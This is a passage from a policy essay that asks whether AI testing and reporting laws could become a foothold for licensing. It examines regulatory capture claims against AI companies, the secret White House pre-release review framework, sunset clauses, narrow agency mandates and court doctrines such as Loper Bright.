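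Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, this time against Dario Amodei. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the company in a long post, writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the laws it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks then wrote that an AI agency would work like the state offices that license American drivers, with long queues of models waiting for approval.

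SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts most of its duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals. This confirms what Amodei said about the exemptions. Sacks has shown that Anthropic lobbies for regulation and could have a selfish motive, but not that the resulting law favors large companies over start-ups.

Anthropic's actions lend more support to the other branch of the foothold objection. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described transparency laws as one of several measures meant to "preserve optionality" and "tee up a fast reaction in the future". He now wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. Within a year, then, a leading sponsor of the mild laws of 2025 was asking for much stronger ones. Amodei's explanation is that Mythos had shown the danger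 to be real, and an option is meant to be used when such evidence appears. A skeptic who isn't convinced by Mythos will see the 2025 laws as a first step toward stronger regulation.

OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out. The two companies disagree on the questions that matter most here:

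| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | CAISI, before the release of the most capable models | Independent evaluators at first, perhaps a government agency later |
| Can the government block a model? | No, the developer decides | Yes, with several options for how, including only through a court |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides those on the same risks | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals |

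OpenAI's package is closer to what Stigler would predict. It would make CAISI permanent and increase its budget, but CAISI would work to a deadline, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the deadline passed. OpenAI would get a government evaluation that customers trust, a single national rulebook and no risk of a veto. The package is also a retreat from the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023, which would have done more to keep out newcomers.

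Anthropic's request is harder to explain as self-interest, since its own models would be among the first to face a possible veto, and Commerce had shown that same month how damaging a forced withdrawal is. But a blocking power could favor closed models even if the law treated all developers alike. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, make a developer restrict access to a model that is already in use. Anthropic could do that within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't, because thousands of people may already have downloaded it, and they can also remove its safeguards. Officials who knew this would probably want more proof of safety from an open-weight developer before release. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but he hasn't explained how they would solve this problem.

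Other large companies have lobbied in the opposite direction. On July 24, 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and about 20 other companies and organizations asked policymakers to protect open-weight models (AI News, 2026). They argued in their letter that such models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia also sells chips to almost anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more people do. Stigler's theory works best for an industry with one shared interest, like the airlines of 1971, and the largest AI companies don't have one.

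### Seven secret pages

The strongest evidence of privileged access comes from the federal framework for reviewing models before release, which grew out of the June executive order. OpenAI was helping to shape the framework by July. Writing for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said it was in "constructive discussions" with the administration and other companies about the testing rules. On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, and told them it would stay private.

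Companies that weren't invited had to rely on leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that uninvited companies wouldn't volunteer their models because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

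Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the White House AI framework. In a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that sharing it only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signers included consumer groups such as Public Citizen, as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation. Gold (2026) confirmed in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

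The administration has not released the document. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had already sued for it on September 1, along with the list of participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. The records total 60 pages, seven of which are the framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

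Reading those seven pages would help a company judge whether its next model is covered, when to hand it over and how to plan a launch around the review. A small laboratory with a weaker model doesn't need this information, because the framework doesn't apply to it. The company at a disadvantage is the next serious challenger, which is about to build a state-of-the-art closed model and has never met the reviewers. Few companies are in this position at any time, but they are the competitors that incumbents have most reason to fear. The 28 organizations state as fact that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories, but say only that it "may" reshape the market or enable capture. Neither their letter nor the press reports identify a company that has lost a customer or delayed a model because of the secrecy.

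Publishing the document would remove most of the advantage, so secrecy is more to blame than testing itself. A skeptic can fairly reply that security testing tends to involve secrecy. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information.

However, access to officials mattered before the framework existed. Sacks could reach the president by phone hours before a signing ceremony, and Commerce acted within a day of Amazon's warning about Fable. No start-up could have expected the same attention. In the August post that The Code preserves, Amodei compares fair institutions to courts. He writes that they can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than "mob justice" does. By that reasoning, knowing the right people would matter less under a published procedure that treats companies equally, but not under a secret one run by a handful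 of officials.

Testing bodies also depend on the companies they test. CAISI relies on developers to hand over their models, and Anthropic has promised it staff and computing power. That gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with its largest partners. People worry about the industry fees that fund drug review for the same reason.

### The exemption for open models

The framework was probably not designed to protect the leading developers, because it leaves their cheapest competitors alone. It excludes open models, and Axios reports that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected it to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps not SpaceX or Meta. The delay and extra security work would then fall mainly on the three companies that a captured process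 ought to favor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of competition from Chinese models, many of which are open.

Some makers of open models don't welcome the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found people who thought it would help companies catch up with the leaders, and others who thought it would push customers toward "government-approved" closed models. The second group expects the same effect that small vendors seem to have experienced after the GDPR. One sign of it would be banks or hospitals requiring a government review in their contracts. There is little sign of this so far, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’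 models*, described a surge of interest in open models when the framework appeared.

Nvidia's access to senior officials may have contributed to the exemption. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which develops open models as well as chips, met Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary the week before officials presented the framework. Nobody has shown that he asked for the exemption or that it wasn't already in the draft. If he did ask for it, one of the world's most valuable companies used its influence to spare thousands of smaller ones a burden. That would be consistent with Stigler's theory, because those smaller companies are Nvidia's customers.

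Officials also told the companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open models later, though most developers of those models weren't there.

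## Do sunset clauses end programs or renew them?

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures renew most of what they put an end date on, usually with changes. When a law does lapse, the cause is often a political dispute that has little to do with whether the law works. A skeptic who accepts a testing body for five years therefore cannot count on it closing if the danger never arrives, which weakens sunset clauses as an answer to the foothold objection.

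### Who has to pass a bill

A sunset clause requires a program's supporters to pass a renewal to keep it, where otherwise its opponents would have to pass a repeal to end it. Let r be the chance that Congress would pass a repeal by a certain date, n the chance that it would pass a renewal, and d the chance that it would pass neither, so that r + n + d = 1. A program closes with probability r if it has no end date and r + d if it has one. If the clause doesn't change how anyone votes, its only effect is to raise the chance of closure by d, the chance of deadlock. With r at 5% and n at 80%, d is 15%, so the chance of closure rises from 5% to 20%.

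Deadlock is common in Congress, so d may be large. But deadlock is a poor way to choose which programs to close. One determined senator can block the renewal of a useful program, and Congress will still renew a useless program if it has powerful supporters.

An end date also weakens the president, because he can't veto an expiry. He can veto a repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. For an AI skeptic who worries about a future White House, this may be the best argument for a sunset clause. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, examines how temporary laws redistribute power.

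Supporters of sunsets also hope that legislators will learn from experience before they renew a law. Kysar (2011) doubts that end dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her case is convincing for taxes but that the answer varies by field. AI seems better suited to sunsets than taxes are, because a few years of testing could change what legislators know about the danger. Someone would still have to collect the evidence before the deadline.

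### Agencies, powers and single rules

Legislators can put an end date on an agency, a legal power or a single rule, and it matters which they choose. A sunset on CAISI, for example, would not affect the export-control powers that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026.

Executives can set end dates too, but their successors can cancel them. Broughel's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* describes a US health department regulation that would have attached expiry dates to most of the department's own rules. The Biden administration withdrew the regulation before it took effect.

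A review clause is weaker than a sunset, because the law stays in force if nobody acts on the review. Frazier reports in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that nine federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. In a later study of 22 agencies, officials revised, clarified or removed text after 90% of reviews. So the result depends heavily on who is in charge. The 90% figure also includes clarifications, which may matter little to a company that wanted a rule removed.

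Frazier also recommends "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the agency responsible for enforcing it shows that it can. His example is California's privacy agency, which fell behind on writing its rules and then had them postponed by a court. A sunrise clause would spare AI companies from arbitrary enforcement by an understaffed office. But it would also make hiring the staff the last step before restrictions begin, so people who want the restrictions would have a strong reason to build the agency quickly. Skeptics should want sunrise clauses on rules that are coming anyway but be wary of any that make new rules easier to pass.

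### What Texas has abolished

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Roughly a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, attracted lobbyists, and closed few important agencies.

Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977 and kept it. A commission reviews most agencies about once every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7% of reviews) and abolished another 54 (9%) but transferred or consolidated their work. At 7% per review, an agency would have about a 75% chance of avoiding outright abolition through four reviews, or nearly half a century.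 A larger share of the federal agencies in Lewis's sample ended through ordinary politics, though he defined an ending differently.

The Texas Lottery Commission recently closed, but its work went on. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass the bill that would have continued the agency, then gave the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. Some agencies are too important to lose. When the bill to continue the Department of Transportation failed in 2009, legislators had to hold a special session to keep the department going, according to the Texas Comptroller.

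The reviews have trimmed regulation more often than they have abolished regulators. According to the commission, reviews in the two sessions before 2025 eliminated 68 types of license, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 businesses and people. An earlier review cut the number of types of alcohol license and permit from 75 to 36. This is the most encouraging part of the record for someone who fears AI licensing, although the commission is reporting on its own work.

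The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used the process to increase the size and scope of government. It blames the rule that makes these bills "must pass". A legislator who wants to save an agency may have to accept whatever else is in the bill. The foundation therefore proposed repealing that rule and having the commission concentrate on abolition.

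In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarizes a comparison of US states that he published with a colleague in 2025. Sunsets on agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, but the gains varied widely between states. He concludes that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit". The comparison can't easily separate the effect of a sunset law from the effect of having a legislature willing to take it seriously.

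### Surveillance: renewed, widened and then allowed to lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an end date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), every renewal set a new date, and Congress made most of its changes to the law in those renewals.

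The April 2024 renewal widened the program. It let agencies collect information on the international drug trade and require help from other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress exempted homes, restaurants and a few other places. Goitein (2026), a critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

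The deadline produced limits as well as wider powers. The same law banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and it tightened supervision of the FBI's searches for Americans' communications. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in it. According to FBI figures reproduced in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law explains only part of the drop, because it wrote into statute approval procedures that the FBI already had. Goitein adds that the FBI failed to track all its searches.

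The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted two years. In April 2026 Congress passed a ten-day extension. Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, credits this to members of both parties who were holding out for a warrant requirement. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Section 702 expired on June 12.

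Collection continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and a court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Six days before the lapse, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

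In November, the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. Some members wanted to put it into the annual defense bill, but that was still undecided by mid-month. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. The lapse has given critics bargaining power, though it has not yet stopped any surveillance.

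### Drug-review fees: a deadline nobody can afford to miss

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's work on new medicines. The authority to collect them lasts five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the agency's goals for the next five years, such as how quickly it should decide on applications. Congress has renewed the fees six times, and the current version runs until September 30, 2027.

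If the fees that drug companies pay the FDA lapsed, the agency would have to lay off reviewers and new drugs would reach patients later. Neither the companies nor patients want that, so renewal is close to certain, and legislators attach other measures to it. The 2007 act that renewed the fees also gave the FDA power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale.

An AI testing body funded in this way would almost certainly outlast its end date. The largest developers would pay for it and help write its goals every five years, which should worry anyone who fears regulatory capture. They would also have a regular chance to make it work faster, which a skeptic might count as a benefit.

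### Cyber threats: a useful law that Congress let lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats with each other or with the government. It resembles AI capacity building more closely than the other federal laws do, because it helps officials get information without restricting anyone.

CISA 2015 reached its ten-year sunset on September 30, 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down over its budget. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that Congress revived the law on November 12, let it lapse again for several days after January 30, and then extended it to the end of September 2026. Another stopgap moved the date to December 11. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator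 Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the defense bill to extend the law through 2035.

So far the damage seems limited. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security would keep its sharing platform running. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, a representative of a network of health organizations says the first lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members. But organizations became less willing to share with the federal government, and he felt that agencies such as the FBI were sharing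 less in return.

For AI, sharing information with the government matters most. Developers will keep testing their models with or without a statute because they need the results. But if a reporting law lapsed, officials would lose access to those results and might have to respond to the next scare with little information. A skeptic who accepts the warning about unprepared governments should count this as a drawback of the sunset clause.

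### The end dates in AI bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put a seven-year sunset in a bill they introduced in September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

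The department would test the models but would not have to approve them, so this is mandatory testing rather than licensing. But the bill doesn't say whether a developer counts as taking part if it releases a model before the tests finish. An official could use that gap to make companies wait.

The bill would end the program after seven years, but it also requires the department to plan for a replacement. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. Congress would receive the plan and six updates before the program expired. The plan must "recommend" licensing requirements, among other things, so the secretary could not report that no licensing is needed. The program would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive.

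This is close to a deliberate foothold. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, calls the bill "A Great First Step" and expects the "eventual permanent framework" to cover systems still in development as well. A skeptic might accept the seven years of testing if the bill required an independent reviewer to report whether the program had found anything that justified keeping it, and left out the instruction to recommend licensing.

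The sunset clause is also loosely drafted. It ends "the program" but does not repeal the separate section containing the duty to take part and the ban on release. Without a program there would be nothing to take part in, so a court would probably treat both as lapsed, but a sentence repealing that section would remove the doubt.

Some federal proposals of 2026 put end dates on obligations instead. In the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in June, the two sections that bind frontier developers would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's preemption of state laws on AI development would also last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies would lose their protection from state laws at about the same time as their federal duties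 ended, and many would probably prefer to renew both. The same draft would extend the cyber-sharing law through fiscal 2035, another case of a renewal being attached to a larger bill.

By late July, Americans for Responsible Innovation was objecting that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that grew out of the draft, had dropped the end date on preemption. It also objected that preemption would begin at once, while the private auditors meant to oversee developers would take years to set up. Supporters of state laws would therefore give up their side of the bargain before they received anything in return. A sunrise clause would fix this timing problem by delaying preemption.

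The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains review clauses. A Commerce Department official would review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year, and every two years would consider whether to raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. The official could not lower them. That protects small developers better than a review alone, because an ambitious official could not use the review to bring more companies under the law.

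Utah's 2024 AI act made some businesses disclose their use of generative AI to consumers and set up a state AI policy office. It was due to expire in May 2025, but that year the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. Much as in Texas, the deadline led legislators to soften the law rather than let it expire.

### Making the date believable, and what it costs

An end date is credible only if people can live with the program's closure. They could probably live without CAISI now, but that would change if federal agencies could use only evaluated frontier models, as OpenAI proposes. Closing the evaluator might then delay purchases across the government. A skeptic who agrees to a temporary testing body should therefore watch for other laws that come to depend on it.

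Renewal should also require its own debate. A statute can't stop a later Congress from slipping a renewal into a defense bill, but it can make that more embarrassing by setting the criteria for renewal in advance and requiring a public assessment well before the deadline. Frazier suggests that university AI law centers could do such work. They would at least have less to lose from closure than the agency's own staff.

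Some powers can continue after a law's sunset date. Section 702 had a clause that kept existing orders in force, and an AI law could similarly let old demands for information continue for months. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can affect behavior after they expire even without such a clause. Companies might keep the testing routines they built to meet a reporting duty, which would be a continuing expense but a worthwhile one if the tests are useful.

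Presidents can also use other powers to keep an expired program running. Congress's main export-control law lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until 2018, when Congress passed the statute that Commerce later used against Anthropic. To prevent this, an AI law would have to bar officials from imposing its expired requirements under another authority.

Certainty about closure makes a laboratory harder to run. Experts who can earn far more at an AI company have less reason to join an agency that may soon close, and developers have less reason to build secure systems for sharing models with it. Suppose that a new laboratory needs a year to hire staff and get equipment, and loses most of its last year as people leave for safer jobs. With a three-year life, it would do one good year of work for three years of spending. With a seven-year life, it would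 do five good years of work, and each would cost less than half as much.

Congress could reduce the loss at the end by deciding on renewal a year early or by allowing time to wind down. Texas lets an abolished agency continue for up to a year, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021).

I would give compulsory duties and penalties short end dates and the laboratory a longer one. Congress can easily bring back reporting forms, but it can't easily rebuild a team of evaluators that has scattered to private companies. The drawback is that the foothold, meaning the staff and equipment, would then last longest. Anyone who gives the danger even a small chance should probably accept that, because a new majority would have to renew the compulsory parts every three years.

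## Can a narrow mandate stop an agency from expanding?

A narrow mandate can stop an agency from taking new powers for itself, if someone is willing to sue. It can't stop Congress from granting those powers later, and it does little to stop other agencies from acting on what the first one learns. So an AI skeptic can rely on it against ambitious officials, but much less against a change of mind in Congress or the White House.

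### Five limits, and who could enforce them

Suppose that Congress writes the statute for CAISI that Winter and Bullock want, and lets a skeptic draft the limits.

| Limit | Who could enforce it | How officials could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of tasks | Courts and congressional committees | Read a vague item on the list broadly |
| No power to make rules or punish anyone | Courts, and companies that ignore a demand | Ask an agency with such powers to act |
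| Limits on the use of reported data | Courts and inspectors general | Treat the data as a lead and find the same facts elsewhere |
| A budget cap | Appropriations committees and federal auditors | Borrow staff and equipment |
| A ban on licensing | Courts, and companies that release models without asking | Make approval a condition of something companies need |

Courts act only when somebody sues, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to comply rather than sue. Congress could also give customers and smaller developers a right to sue, though they would still have to show that the agency had harmed them. A budget cap would have to count in-kind help, such as the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised CAISI, because it wouldn't appear in any appropriation.

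The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a model for limiting how agencies use data. It bars officials from using the information companies share to regulate those companies' lawful activities, though the information may inform cybersecurity rules. A similar law for AI without that exception would stop BIS from basing an export control on a test that a developer had volunteered for.

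Legal limits on an agency last only as long as Congress keeps them. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war. The next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

### Control by procedure

In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that legislators care so much about an agency's procedures because politicians often can't correct an agency after it has strayed, even if they notice at once.

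Their models have two dimensions, but one is enough to show the problem. Put AI policy on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a license for every model). The House prefers 2, the Senate 4 and the president 7, and they agree on a law that sets policy at 3. The agency then carries out the law in a way that moves policy to 6. Both chambers want to return to 3, but the president prefers 6 and vetoes their bill. The new policy stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. The agency would be equally safe from correction anywhere between 2 and 7, because returning to 3 would make at least one of the three worse off.

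Legislators therefore try to prevent the agency from straying in the first place. They can make it announce its plans, take comments, hold hearings and justify its decision in writing. These steps are slow and public, so people who supported the original deal have time to object before the new policy gains supporters of its own. Legislators can also decide whether the burden of proof falls on the government or on companies. A drug company must prove that its product is safe, but McCubbins and colleagues write that the government had to prove a chemical was dangerous. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular action by adding a line to a large spending bill.

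They say much of this is meant to "stack the deck" for the groups that the original law favored. A skeptic could do the same by requiring a testing body to publish every proposed test, consult open-source developers and show that each new test is worth its cost. But an agency built to respond to certain groups will also follow them when they change their minds. If the largest developers have the most influence and come to favor compulsory testing, the agency may push for it too.

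It is also unclear how well deck-stacking works. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined comments on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to help. This is only one case, but it suggests that a comment process can favor those with the most to lose, who in AI testing would probably be the developers.

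Procedures also have exceptions for emergencies. An agency can skip public comment or the waiting period if it has "good cause". BIS skipped the normal 30-day wait when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2023, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Since restrictions have often followed disasters, slow procedures may not apply when a skeptic most needs them.

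Congress can also replace the mandate, even if the agency stays within its powers. The first federal air pollution law, passed in 1955, dealt only with research and information. A 1963 act allowed federal officials to take legal action in a few circumstances, and by 1970 Congress had made air pollution a federal responsibility and given it to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). McCubbins and colleagues link the shift to the changing views of state and local officials, who came to see that states were duplicating each other's research and that places could compete for factories by relaxing their rules.

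### A ban in an order and a ban in a statute

The no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 is a weak limit, partly because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A president can also revoke an order alone, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A statutory ban on licensing would stay in force until Congress repealed it, and a developer could usually ask a court to set aside an agency action that violated it.

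But a statute would need broader wording than the order's clause, which covers only one section. It would have to forbid officials from using any law to require approval for the release of an AI model. Congress would probably insist on exceptions, for example to keep models away from foreign militaries. Those exceptions would matter as much as the ban, since Commerce used a regulation about foreign military intelligence against Anthropic in June.

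A later Congress could undo even a strong ban with one clear sentence. The ban would still help stop an agency from using a vague law to expand, because judges would have to reconcile that law with an explicit prohibition.

### What the Supreme Court has made harder

For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to the agency's view, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

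A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that a motor of more than one horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department, whereas today it would decide for itself which definition was better.

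An agency that stretched the term "frontier model" to cover smaller developers would face the same test. But *Loper Bright* does not help if Congress has expressly told the agency to define the term, as Winter and Bullock recommend. A skeptic should prefer a definition that only the legislature can change, like the one in California's SB 53.

The major questions doctrine limits larger expansions by requiring an agency to show clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of extraordinary economic and political importance. As Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation* describes, the Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan to change how power plants generate electricity. A testing body that tried to license frontier models under a statute about evaluation would very probably lose in court.

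A president relying on a broader law might do better. In February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to rule out the tariffs, and the dissenters thought the law clearly allowed them.

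The U.S. Supreme Court's tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), doesn't rule out AI licensing under the same law. The opinion quotes a passage of the law that lets the president act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise" on property in which foreigners have an interest. The Court treated tariffs as different in kind from the law's powers to block or prohibit transactions. Licensing foreign access to an AI model would look much more like a use of those powers.

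Courts are also slow. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but left them in place during the appeals, so some lasted about a year. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for only 12 days, and a delay that short could end before a court ruled on it.

Export controls are even harder to challenge. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most actions under the 2018 export-control statute from that act's rules on court review. A company that received a letter like Anthropic's might have to prove that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

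Neither doctrine limits new legislation, because both concern what Congress has already authorized. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes that Congress can still give an agency wide discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. If Congress passed a clear licensing statute, the major questions doctrine would not be an obstacle.

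### A reporting duty that grew for forty years

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best American example of a reporting duty that expanded greatly but remained a reporting duty. Since Congress created it in 1986, factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals, and the EPA has had to publish the figures.

Most of the growth shows up in EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program* and later agency announcements:

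| Year | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Facilities began reporting how they manage chemical waste | Congress |
| 1995 | 286 more chemicals | EPA |
| 1998 | Seven more industries, including mining and electric utilities | EPA |
| 2019 | More than 150 PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, with more to follow automatically each year | Congress |
| 2026 | One more PFAS, making 206 | Automatic, under the 2019 law |

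The reporting requirements grew faster than the number of facilities reporting. More than 22,000 facilities reported in 1988 and more than 25,000 in 2001. By 2021 the list had grown to over 760 chemicals, but the number of facilities reporting had fallen to nearly 21,000 (EPA, 2021). The reporting threshold for the newest PFAS on the list is 100 pounds a year, compared with 10,000 for most chemicals that a facility uses (EPA, 2026).

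The agency has also tried to shrink the duty. In December 2006 it issued a rule that let more facilities file a short form. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) criticized the rule for reducing the information available to communities, and Congress reversed it in 2009 through a spending bill. Congress insisted on more paperwork than the agency wanted, the opposite of what Niskanen's theory would predict.

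The fall in reported releases between 1988 and 1995 doesn't prove that disclosure made factories cleaner. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a chemical and releases 1,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases in proportion, it falls below the reporting threshold and stops reporting. Its recorded releases drop by 100%, while its real ones drop by about 6%. An EPA summary of *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds*, a study of Massachusetts, attributes up to 40% of the state's recorded decline to this effect.

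Researchers have also compared chemicals the EPA added in 1995 with those already on the list. Bennear found little evidence that releases of the two groups followed different trends within the same facility, though some factories may already have made the easy improvements. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms cut their total emissions after the expansion but did not significantly cut the most harmful ones. Smaller plants and privately owned firms improved faster. So disclosure may have changed some companies' behavior, but probably by less than the headline totals suggest.

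The inventory's data supported later rules, as Congress intended. One of the law's stated purposes, quoted by the EPA, is to "aid in the development of appropriate regulations, guidelines, and standards". Supporters of tighter limits on toxic air pollution cited the first national totals, and Congress passed such limits in 1990, though it had been debating them for years. The EPA also uses the data to decide which chemicals to examine under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a separate law that lets it restrict them. About two-thirds of the chemicals on its 2014 priority list under that law were also in the inventory, according to the EPA's *TSCA and TRI*.

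The foothold objection therefore covers two separate dangers, growth in scope and growth in power. The inventory gained chemicals, industries and questions, but it has never required a factory to get permission to release anything, so a ban on licensing would not have affected its growth. A closed list of tasks would not have limited it either, because collecting reports on 760 chemicals is the same task as collecting them on 300. To limit that kind of growth, legislators would have to fix the thresholds and questions in the statute.

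The restrictions came from other laws, and the EPA already administered the main ones. The Commerce Department would be in a similar position if it ran an AI reporting program, because it already administers export controls. A skeptic would be safer with reports going to an office that has no related regulatory programs, but only if the law also barred that office from passing them on.

### Voluntary standards that others make binding

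NIST, which houses CAISI, shows that an agency can stay within its mandate while its work becomes compulsory. Congress founded it in 1901, and it still has no general power to regulate companies. But states write NIST's handbook for scales and fuel pumps into their laws, which gives it legal force.

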